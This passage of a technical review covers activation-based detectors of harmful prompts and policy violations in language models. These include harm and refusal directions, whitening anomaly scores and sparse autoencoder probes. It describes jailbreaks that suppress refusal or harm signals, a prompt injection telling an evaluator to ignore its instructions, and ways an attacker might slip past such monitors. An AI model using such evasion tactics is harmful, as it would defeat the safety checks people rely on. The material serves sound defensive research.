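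The same test showed differences between kinds of harm. For requests involving hate, harassment and violence, Zhao and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations the opposite way, towards harmlessness. The model answered "No" every time when they used the direction for that category or the one for adult content. It did so only 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning, and 52% with an average over all categories. The hate category's harmfulness direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other categories' harmfulness directions, while its refusal direction averaged 0.89 with their refusal directions.

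A cosine of 0.6 is far below the near-perfect agreement between Shah and colleagues' probes, although both studies took their harmful questions from the same dataset. If all 55 directions had equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.6, the dominant direction would account for 61% of the total, and the effective rank at 95% would be 49. The studies used different models, tokens and parts of the layer, any of which could explain the gap. Both results allow for a shared harm component, but its size depends on the measurement.

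### Detectors that learn refusals by mistake

A detector fitted on refused and answered prompts learns to predict whether the model will refuse. It would tend to flag the question about the lights if the model wrongly refuses it, and to miss the harmful requests that the model answers, which most need a separate detector. Labelling the prompts by harm doesn't fully solve this. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the training set and answers every harmless one, the two sets of labels are identical, and a detector at the last formatting token can still learn refusal.

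It is safer to use the last token of the instruction and to test the detector on both harmless prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, which compares an activation with the average harmful and harmless activations across all layers. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless prompts that the models had refused. Measuring harmfulness instead of refusal helps, but the detector caught only 59% of the harmful prompts that Llama-3 had answered and 55% of those that Qwen2 had answered, compared with 94% for Llama-2.

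Disguised requests can also weaken the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks based on a fictional persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal returned over the first 32 tokens of the model's response, strongly for the persona and reworded prompts and more weakly for the code prompts. A detector that covers the response could therefore catch some requests that a detector on the prompt misses.

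The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also varies by layer. Chua and colleagues found them closely aligned around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found no such alignment in a multilingual model, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The two studies define refusal differently. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from harmful and harmless prompts and changed only the token position, whereas *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compares cases where the model refused with cases where it complied. A "refusal direction" computed from harmful and harmless prompts can therefore be largely a harm direction in the middle layers.

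### Two ways of pooling the same layer

Llorente-Saguer measured how much the direction depends on pooling, the step that reduces the activations of many tokens to one vector. On the four instruction-tuned models, he used the same layer and chat-formatted prompts to fit one direction to the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens and another to the last token's activation. The directions were 73 degrees apart on average, yet each reached a mean AUROC of 0.99 on vectors pooled the same way as those it was fitted to.

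Llorente-Saguer fitted the first direction with the smoothed AUROC and the second with the difference of means, but this explains little of the 73-degree angle between them. When he applied both methods to identical vectors, the resulting directions differed by only 9 degrees on average. Pooling matters more because it changes the vectors. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, so it can combine numbers from many tokens into a vector that matches none of their activations. The other pooling method uses the last formatting token, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. The angle may therefore partly reflect the difference between harm and refusal, though his measurements aren't enough to confirm this.

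The directions also worked fairly well when swapped. The direction from the largest values scored 0.983 on last-token activations, and the last-token direction scored 0.940 on the largest values. This is possible because an angle of 73 degrees preserves 29% of the distance between the class means. If two classes are 10 standard deviations apart along one direction and have equal spread in all directions, they are 2.9 apart along the other, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Many quite different directions can therefore be good detectors.

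He also compared the harm direction with the main axis of variation among harmless prompts (their first principal component). The angle between them averaged 82 degrees across all 12 models, compared with 88 degrees for random directions. Only about 2% of the harm direction's squared length lies along the main axis, so harmful prompts are not just extreme cases of the largest difference among harmless ones. As a detector, the main axis had a mean AUROC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.64 of a random direction. The harm signal could still overlap with later principal components, which this angle doesn't measure.

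### Information that the model holds but may not use

Good separation shows that information about harm is *decodable* from the activations, meaning that a probe can recover it, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that the probe may respond to something that merely accompanies harm, and that later layers may never use what the probe has found.

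Flat boundaries also separate many kinds of prompts that have nothing to do with harm. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found that a flat boundary could perfectly separate most pairs of scientific topics in the activations of 11 models. In their instruction-tuned models, it could also separate identical questions with and without a 15-token instruction to think step by step. Almost any consistent difference between two sets of prompts may produce such a boundary, so finding one between harmful and harmless prompts is weak evidence that harm has its own region of activation space.

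To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change them and see whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this for vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet replacing the activations changed the answer.

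Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar gap in the language model OLMo-3-7B. A probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage of training. He then swapped parts of the three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping more of the subspace changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. About three-quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the subspace. This was a causal test on one model, and a smaller check suggested that Llama-3.1-8B draws on moral content more broadly when it refuses.

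The evidence that the model uses Shah and colleagues' dominant direction to recognise harm is mixed. Pushing activations strongly along the direction raised the share of safe responses on a set of 100 harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%. But deleting it left the share almost unchanged, at 91%, and deletion should have had a larger effect if the model relied on it. A strong push can also move activations to values that ordinary text never produces, so its effect may not reflect what the direction normally does.

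A detector can work even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads, as long as that direction continues to track harm in new text. It would still be reassuring if the model did use the direction, because an attacker can't easily suppress information the model needs for a harmful answer without spoiling the answer. An attacker could remove an incidental signal, such as a style of phrasing, and still get a usable answer.

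### What "a harmful region" can mean

For a given model, layer and pooling method, the evidence indicates that most plainly worded harmful prompts lie further along some direction than harmless ones. This is a much weaker claim than saying that harmful content occupies a region, because a threshold along that direction divides the whole space in two, and the flagged side includes activations unlike any the detector was fitted on.

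The evidence suggests that many kinds of harmful content share a component, but it doesn't show that one direction represents all of them equally well. The shared component is probably smaller for violations of written rules, since the direction Sadhu and colleagues fitted to data pooled across domains did much worse on a new dataset than directions fitted within a single domain. Sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, are used to look for finer divisions.

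None of the studies here shows that a model has a single harm direction. Zhao and colleagues showed that one harmfulness direction can change a model's assessment of a request, but other directions that detect harm may not, so each new direction needs its own test of whether the model uses it.

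## Can violations be detected as departures from compliant text?

A probe needs examples of violations, and an organisation with hundreds of rules can't collect examples of every way to break them. It usually has plenty of compliant text, though, and *anomaly detection* models only that. The detector records where compliant activations lie and how much they vary, then flags any text whose activation is too far from them. The whitening method of Rachmil and colleagues does this. It works only if violations lie further from typical compliant text than other compliant text does.

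### From compliant activations to a score

Rachmil and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reference texts. For each rule, it wrote a user's message, a reply that follows the rule and a reply that breaks it. For example, one version of the discount rule also forbids the agent from revealing the 15% limit. In the compliant reply, the agent declines to name a maximum, and in the violating reply, it names 20%.

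Only the compliant texts enter the next calculation. The model processes each one, and the detector takes the last token's activation $x_i$ at a given layer. From $N$ such activations it computes the mean and the covariance matrix:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The *principal components* of these activations are perpendicular unit directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the compliant texts vary along them. The variance along $u_j$ is $\lambda_j$. The method keeps only the first 15 components.

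*Whitening* puts the 15 on a common scale. For a new activation $x$, the detector subtracts the mean, measures how far the result extends along each component, and divides by the standard deviation there. The score is the length of the resulting list of 15 numbers:

$$y_j = \frac{u_j \cdot (x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{y_1^2 + \dots + y_{15}^2}$$

After whitening, the components are uncorrelated, and the compliant texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 along each one. The 15 squared values therefore average 1 each, so a typical compliant text scores about 3.9, the square root of 15. The detector flags a text if its score exceeds the threshold.

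Suppose there are only two components, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

| Departure from the mean | Length before whitening | After whitening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 4) | 4 |

Both texts are equally far from the mean in the original space. The first is one standard deviation from it, which is common for compliant text, while the second is four standard deviations from it along a component on which compliant texts vary little.

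Rachmil and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradient descent, but it still needs labelled violations. They set aside 20 of the 100 examples in each policy category, both compliant and violating, to choose the layer and the threshold. The threshold is the one that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (Youden's statistic). With so few examples and 32 layers to choose from in Llama-3.1-8B, chance probably affects which layer is selected. The choice matters because, in that model on the DynaBench test set, separation was best in the early layers for information leaks and near the end for breaches of transaction rules.

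### Why most dimensions have to go

If the detector kept every component, its score would be the *Mahalanobis distance*, which also measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

With 15 components, the whitening score is the Mahalanobis distance within the 15-dimensional subspace.

The full distance requires the inverse of $\Sigma$, which doesn't exist when there are fewer reference texts than dimensions. Each category here has at most 80 compliant texts. Once their mean is subtracted, 80 points span at most 79 dimensions, so in a 4,096-dimensional space the estimated variance is zero in at least 4,017 directions. A new text will almost certainly differ from the mean along some of these directions, and computing its distance would then require dividing by zero.

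Restricting the calculation to the 79 directions with some variance doesn't help much. If the 80 reference texts span all 79 directions, each has a squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of exactly $(N-1)^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of texts. This is about 78, which puts every text about 8.8 from the mean, so the distance can't distinguish typical compliant texts from odd ones among the texts that defined it.

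The smallest of the 79 variances are also the least reliable. The reference texts vary little along those directions partly by chance, so the detector divides by numbers that are too small and exaggerates ordinary departures. Keeping only the leading components avoids this. Shrinkage instead makes $\Sigma$ invertible without discarding any components.

### Results on DynaBench

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations between a user and an agent, to test whether a detector can apply rules it has not seen before. With industry partners, they chose 12 categories of business impact, such as brand reputation and information leakage, and 16 ways a detector could fail. For each combination, they wrote a policy and described by hand how the agent breaks or follows it, then used language models to help write the dialogue. The median policy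 has ten rules, and the longest has 91. The median conversation has three turns. A conversation counts as a violation if the agent breaks at least one rule.

Rachmil and colleagues compared whitening to three other methods: linear probes fitted to the same generated examples, language models prompted to judge each conversation, and a guard model that Hoover and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of examples.

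| Detector | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, one per category | 44.7% |
| Linear probe, joint | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B guard model | 73.1% |
| Whitening, Mistral-7B | 66.8% |
| Whitening, Gemma-2-9B | 75.2% |
| Whitening, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% |
| Whitening, Qwen3-8B | 78.4% |
| Whitening, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% |

With activations from Qwen3-8B, whitening scored 78.4%, about 15 points above the joint probe. Its best result, 86.0%, is 22 points above the probe but used a different model's activations. Whitening's score varies by 19 points depending on which model supplies the activations, and an organisation can't know in advance which model will suit its policies. The 86.0% may also be a few points too high by chance, because whitening on Qwen2.5-7B reached 82.2% in the separate comparison with the Mahalanobis distance.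 In that comparison, the distance to the nearest compliant examples scored 3.7 points below whitening on Qwen2.5-7B and 8.1 points below it on Llama-3.1-8B.

An F1 score around 60% is little evidence that a detector works on this test set. The error rates for each category imply that slightly under half of the test conversations are violations, so flagging every conversation would give an F1 of roughly 63%. The joint probe scores about the same, and Qwen3-8B as a judge scores lower.

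The probes' weak results are surprising, because Sadhu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.939 on regulations with only ten labelled pairs. The most likely reason for the difference is that they fitted and tested within the same dataset, whereas the probes here were fitted on short generated exchanges, mostly with a single turn, and tested on much longer conversations. A probe can pick up whatever distinguishes GPT-4o's good replies from its bad ones, and this may not carry over. Whitening may be less affected because the bad replies don't influence its components. Better penalty tuning or more varied examples might also close much of the gap. One weakness of the benchmark is that word choice alone nearly separates the two classes in its test set, as Sadhu and colleagues found.

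Whitening the activations of guard models also detected violations better than the guards' own written verdicts. On DynaGuard-8B, whitening reached an F1 of 80.6%, compared with 73.1% for the verdicts. Whitening on Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard-8B was built from, scored only 2.2 points lower, so most of the usable information was present before the guard's specialised training.

Detection works better when the reference texts are specific to a category. AUROC was 0.67 with one mean and covariance shared across all 12 categories, and 0.84 with separate ones for each. A shared reference must cover everything from medical privacy to game characters, so its leading components probably describe differences between topics, which obscure the smaller effect of a violation. But F1 rose from 67% with one group to 82% with four, then fell to 76% with eight and 75% with twelve. Four groups may do better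 than twelve because merging related categories gives each covariance matrix more examples.

Rachmil and colleagues also added text that told the evaluator to ignore its instructions and judge an obvious phishing message instead. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 70.1% to 53.9%, but lowered the F1 of whitening on Llama-3.1-8B only from 75.6% to 72.4%. The attack depends on the evaluator following instructions, whereas whitening measures how far activations are from the compliant mean. An attack designed to bring activations closer to that mean would be a harder test.

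### A single angle from ordinary prompts

An even simpler anomaly detector is LatentBiopsy, which Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, applied to harmful prompts. It computes the first principal component $c$ of the last-token activations of 200 ordinary Alpaca instructions. For each new prompt it measures the angle between the activation and that component:

$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

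It then fits a normal distribution to the 200 angles and scores a prompt by how improbable its angle is. This ranks prompts by how many standard deviations their angles are from the mean, in either direction.

The direction of the difference has to be left open because it was opposite in the two model families he tested. In the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, ordinary prompts averaged 67 degrees from the component and harmful ones 104. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary prompts averaged 104 degrees and harmful ones 78. Each difference is about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the angles for ordinary prompts.

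Across six versions of these models, AUROC was at least 0.937 for separating harmful AdvBench prompts from ordinary instructions and 1.000 for separating them from the hard negatives in XSTest. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the harmful prompts in the test set, which inflates the first figure. The inflation is limited because AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between the best and worst layers.

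A larger concern is that the angles of the harmful prompts varied by only 2 or 3 degrees, roughly a ninth to a fifth as much as those of ordinary prompts. LatentBiopsy suggests that AdvBench's narrow sentence template may explain this. It also uses the last token's activation and describes no step to remove final punctuation, so the detector may partly have been recognising AdvBench's full stops.

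A month later, Llorente-Saguer included similar scores in his study of 12 models, this time with final punctuation removed and two more collections of harmful prompts. Three of the scores were fitted without harmful examples: the angle from the average ordinary prompt, the projection onto the first principal component, and how unlikely the text was under the model. None of the three reached an AUROC of 0.78. At a 1% false-positive rate, each caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts on every model, while the directions fitted to labelled examples caught 71% to 80% on average. On 7 of the 12 models, the angle had a lower AUROC than a random direction.

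Unlike the first study, the second measured the angle from the mean activation instead of from the first component, and it used max pooling instead of the last token's activation. The change in angle can't explain much of the difference in results, at least for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first study also tried the angle from the mean and obtained an AUROC of 0.951 on that model, compared with 0.661 in the second. The main remaining possible explanations are the pooling, the punctuation and the prompts.

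The harm direction lies about 82 degrees from the first component, so that component was unlikely to be useful for detecting harm. Still, on two versions of Qwen3.5, the angle separated harmful prompts from XSTest with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.971. Whether an anomaly score works can depend heavily on which harmless texts it must distinguish from the harmful ones.

### Unusual text that breaks no rule

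An anomaly detector measures how unusual a text is, and text can be unusual for permitted reasons. In the two-component example, a departure of (8, 0) is four standard deviations from the mean and scores 4, the same as (0, 2). If the first component reflects the length of a conversation and the second reflects whether the agent broke a rule, the detector gives a very long permitted conversation the same score as a violation.

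Such false alarms can be common on DynaBench. Rachmil and colleagues report that whitening flagged 14% to 17% of compliant conversations in the five largest categories, 41% of those about US health privacy law, and 83% of those about transactions, the category that covers discounts. Transactions make up only 0.5% of the test set, so the 83% figure is based on very few conversations. The choice of threshold could also explain it, because with Llama-3.1-8B the best layer ranked violations in this category above compliant conversations with an AUROC of 0.98.

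A change of format can make even compliant text look unusual. Rachmil and colleagues tested whitening on records of agents handling airline bookings from the τ-bench benchmark, 25 with violations and 25 without. These records contain tool calls and execution errors that the reference texts lack. The AUROC was 0.87, so violations still tended to score higher, but F1 at the original threshold was only 0.67. Flagging all 50 records would give the same F1, which suggests that most of the compliant records scored above the threshold.

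Resetting the threshold with 14 labelled records raised F1 to 0.86. Using all 50 gave 0.87, but this meant setting and testing the threshold on the same records. The gain from 14 is more encouraging, but an organisation would need to notice the problem and find some real violations before it could reset the threshold.

Another remedy is to measure the distance to violating text as well. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) computes one mean, or prototype, for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, then compares a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each. Suppose the violating mean in the example is at (0, 2). The unusual permitted text at (8, 0) is 4 from the compliant mean and 5.7 from the violating one, so the detector lets it pass. The text at (0, 2) is also 4 from the compliant mean but 0 from the violating one,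 so the detector flags it.

Both classes share one covariance matrix, which has a consequence for what kind of method this is. The difference between the squared distances is

$$d_M^2(x,\mu_-) - d_M^2(x,\mu_+) = 2(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is a projection onto the LDA direction, so choosing the nearer prototype at a single layer is the same as using a linear probe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues then combine results from several layers, using learned weights that are zero for most layers. They keep all dimensions and stabilise the inverse with a ridge method, which is related to shrinkage.

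The detector was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on eight collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Average F1 ranged from 86.0% with Qwen3-8B to 90.2% with OLMo2-7B. When the detector used only the last layer, replacing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for spread, raised F1 by 6 to 10 points. Adding more layers raised it by another 0.6 to 3.4 points. The detector flagged about 1% of prompts in benign test sets.

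These results are for general harm, where labelled examples are plentiful, and they can't be compared directly with the DynaBench scores. About 1,000 training prompts were enough for competitive results, ten times as many as whitening uses for a policy category. An organisation with only a few examples of violations can estimate the compliant mean and covariance well, but its violating prototype may reflect only the kinds of violation it has already seen. A new kind could then be closer to the compliant mean than to that prototype, though an anomaly detector might still flag it.

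### Violations that leave the score unchanged

Keeping only 15 components creates the opposite risk, because a violation may differ from compliant text only in the components that were dropped. Suppose the detector in the two-component example keeps only the first component. The violation with departure (0, 2), which scored 4, now scores 0, making it appear more typical than almost any compliant text.

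Keeping more components only partly addresses this. With 80 compliant texts, the method can find at most 79 components, so even if the detector keeps them all, a departure in the other 4,017 directions doesn't affect the score. A second score could measure the length of the discarded part of $x - \mu$, which would be 2 for the hidden violation in the example. But that score would also rise whenever harmless text differed from the compliant texts in the discarded directions, so the added false alarms might outweigh the added detections.

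Even a violation along a kept component can be hard to detect, because the score adds up variation from all 15. Suppose the activations are normally distributed and a violation shifts one whitened component by three standard deviations. A probe along that component would have an AUROC of 0.98. The length of the whitened vector, which can be used without knowing in advance what a violation looks like, would have an AUROC of about 0.83, because ordinary variation along the other 14 components obscures the shift.

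Whitening does well on DynaBench despite these losses, perhaps partly because its layer is chosen using labelled violations. The procedure tries every layer and keeps one where those violations stand out along the leading components. This helps it detect similar violations. But when text breaks a rule in some other way, its departure from compliant text at the chosen layer may lie mostly in the discarded directions. The only way to find out is to test the detector on real examples of that violation.

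## Do sparse autoencoders detect harmful content better than ordinary probes?

In the comparisons so far, detectors built on *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) have rarely beaten a well-built ordinary probe, and they have often done worse on unfamiliar text. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Whitening also uses a few directions, but it uses the same 15 for every text in a category, while an SAE can use different ones for every token. Researchers hoped that some of the SAE directions would correspond to concepts such as weapons or threats, which would make a detector easier to check and let it learn from fewer examples. SAEs are more useful for finding out why a detector makes mistakes.

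### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ of numbers that are zero or positive, one for each *latent*. The decoder turns this list into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation. In the version that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use, slightly simplified,

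$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and $z$ gives the amount of each direction to add. The SAE learns $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ from a large collection of text without any labels. In the classic design, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j z_j$$

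The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the approximation is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent, so training leaves most of them at zero for any given token. Newer designs often drop the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every value below a threshold to zero.

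Suppose an activation has two numbers and an SAE has three latents, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is $7\beta$ for the first solution and $5\beta$ for the second, so training favours the single latent. If texts about poisons often produce activations along (0.6, 0.8), the third latent will respond to those texts, even though nobody labelled them.

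*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. SAEs for much larger models are now freely available. For example, Gemma-2-9B has activations of 3,584 numbers, and its published SAEs include versions with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. In one 131,000-latent version, an average of 114 latents are active for each token.

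### From 131,000 latents to 16

An SAE therefore makes the description of an activation longer, and engineers get a short list of numbers only by selecting a few latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, select them by comparing class means. They compute each latent's average value on the training texts of either class and keep the $k$ latents with the largest gap:

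$$\text{gap}_j = \left| \bar{z}_j^{\,+} - \bar{z}_j^{\,-} \right|$$

The latents and values below are invented.

| Latent responds to | Mean, disallowed texts | Mean, allowed texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Requests for instructions | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Cooking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Politeness | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With $k = 2$, the detector keeps the latents for weapons and for instructions. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each, usually with a penalty that can set weights to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues use 16 latents for a probe that people can interpret and 128 for accuracy.

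This selection rule is crude. It considers each latent separately, so it may keep several latents that respond to the same words and miss one that helps only in combination with others. It also favours latents whose values are generally large, because it doesn't divide by their spread.

The resulting detector is a small neural network whose first layer was fixed before anyone labelled a text. It can run with little computation. Computing all 32,768 latents of an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B takes about 134 million multiplications per token, which is 1.7% of the model's own computation. A detector that uses 16 latents needs only about 66,000, as long as it can compute each latent separately. This is possible with JumpReLU but not with TopK, because whether TopK keeps one latent depends on the values of all the others.

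### Why latents might make better detectors

An ordinary probe has to find a useful direction in a 3,584-dimensional space from labelled examples alone. If a sparse autoencoder already has a latent for the right concept, the probe only has to identify that latent, which should take fewer examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should also be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training texts.

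The other attraction is that people can name latents. In *automatic interpretation*, a language model receives texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of living rooms". An engineer who finds that a harm detector uses a latent for final punctuation can remove that latent and refit the weights, which is called *pruning*. An ordinary probe has no named inputs to inspect, because a single coordinate of an activation usually has no meaning of its own.

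In October 2024, Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* made it an open question whether latents improve detection. ("Dictionary learning" is another name for what an SAE does.) According to the full write-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They fitted the classifiers to synthetic prompts and tested them on several held-out datasets. For some of the SAEs, they added biology text to the training data to get more detailed biology latents.

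The SAE classifiers did slightly better than ordinary probes, though later researchers describe the SAE classifiers as weaker on unfamiliar data. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. The comparison covered only one narrow subject. It also used max pooling for both kinds of classifier, which keeps only the largest value each number reaches in the prompt and probably put the ordinary activations at a disadvantage.

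Max pooling makes sense for latents. A latent that represents weapons is zero on most tokens, so its largest value shows whether weapons came up anywhere in the prompt. The largest value of a raw coordinate can't be interpreted this way. Max pooling raw activations weakened Sadhu and colleagues' compliance score but did little harm in Llorente-Saguer's study.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on a much wider range of tasks. They assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and trained probes on the last token's activation, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Only three of the tasks are about harm (toxic prompts, hate speech and offensive language), though spam could count as a fourth. The others include predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether a place is in Manhattan and which sport an athlete played.

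Kantamneni and colleagues simulate an engineer who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation texts. They then measure the chosen method's AUROC on test texts. At first, the engineer has five methods that use ordinary activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers then add SAE probes to the options and repeat the procedure. If SAE probes are useful, the average test AUROC should rise.

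With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on the validation texts for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUROC. An extra option can lower performance because the choice depends on a limited number of validation texts, so a method that does well on them by luck can be chosen over one that would have done better on the test texts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once makes this more likely. They therefore also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary one, and the SAE probe still did worse.

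Large, balanced datasets leave little room for an advantage from latents, so the more important tests used difficult conditions:

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive texts | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
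| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The result for scarce data is the strongest evidence against SAEs, because a short list of meaningful latents should help most when there are few examples. One explanation is that choosing the latents also requires examples. With one disallowed and one allowed text, the last token of each activates about a hundred latents, and nearly all of those active for only one text look like differences between the classes. Two labeled examples aren't enough to tell which of these latents relate to the rule.

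Distribution shift revealed a different problem. A single latent recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on the same sentences in French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and it responded less in each of the other languages tested than in English, so it was closer to a latent for the English words than for the concept of a living room.

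The main tests used only the last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried max pooling across all tokens on 60 of the datasets. SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on only 2.2% of datasets when they also used the last token, but on 19.6% when they used max pooling. When the researchers let the ordinary probes use all the tokens too, by learning how much weight to give each one, SAE probes did better on only 8.7% of datasets.

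*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which early results favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once the team found a strong alternative. The same problem affects a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes did better on safety-related datasets. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the study compared SAE probes that used many tokens with ordinary probes that used only one.

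### Results on harmful intent, harassment and violence

The 113 datasets provide little evidence about detecting harmful content, but two other teams tested this directly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of jailbreak not used in training. They had expected a probe on a few latents to rely less on accidental features of the training prompts, and so to work better on new jailbreaks.

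The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were close to perfect. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The ordinary probes left so little room for improvement that the test could show a disadvantage for SAEs but not a large advantage.

A month later, two OpenAI researchers reached a more favourable conclusion. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used activations from a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents and had been trained on 136 billion tokens of general text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. They compared three kinds of probe:

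- An ordinary probe uses the activation of the passage's last token.
- An SAE probe takes each latent's largest value over all tokens, then keeps the 1,000 latents with the largest gap between the class means.
- A prompted probe appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and uses the activation of the last token after the question.

The SAE probe outperformed the ordinary probe on both harassment and violence. The prompted probe did best with few labelled passages, but the SAE probe caught up as the number grew. Adding the question requires the model to process the passage again, so Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when the extra compute is acceptable and SAE probes when it isn't. With the full training set, ten latents were enough for competitive results on harassment. The test sets had only 149 positive passages for harassment and 222 for violence. If the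 AUROC for harassment was around 0.9, its standard error was about 0.018, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

However, the SAE probe used information from every token, while the ordinary probe used only the last one. Tillman and Mossing tried max pooling on raw activations, which made the ordinary probe worse, but they didn't try a probe that learns how to weight the tokens. Their results show that latents are a good way to combine information from many tokens, but not that they are better than the best ordinary probe that uses all the tokens.

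Another of their results suggests that pooling explains much of the advantage. On film reviews, where the last token seems to contain most of the information about sentiment, the pooled SAE probe did worse than the ordinary probe when there was little training data. An SAE probe on the last token alone was about as good as the ordinary one. This isn't surprising, because the last-token version used the latents' values before the step that sets most of them to zero. At that point each value is a linear function of the activation, so a logistic regression on 1,000 of them is still a linear probe, with a different penalty and a restricted choice of directions.

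Tillman and Mossing also trained the probes on English passages only and tested them on other languages. The SAE probes did worse there than ordinary probes that had performed equally well on English. Latents tied to English words, like the one for "living room", would produce this pattern. Someone who needs a detector for several languages therefore has reason to be careful with SAEs, or at least to include every language in the labelled examples. The methods generalized about equally well from single messages to conversations.

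### Would better SAEs change the result?

SAE probes may have done badly because the SAEs themselves were poor. Kantamneni and colleagues used a smaller model to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Delisle and Tan identify a more specific flaw. Some tokens have *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these made the first principal component responsible for 70% to 99.9% of all variation. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction by reproducing that one component and little else. If it reproduces the component almost perfectly, the true error on everything else is

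$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w_1}$$

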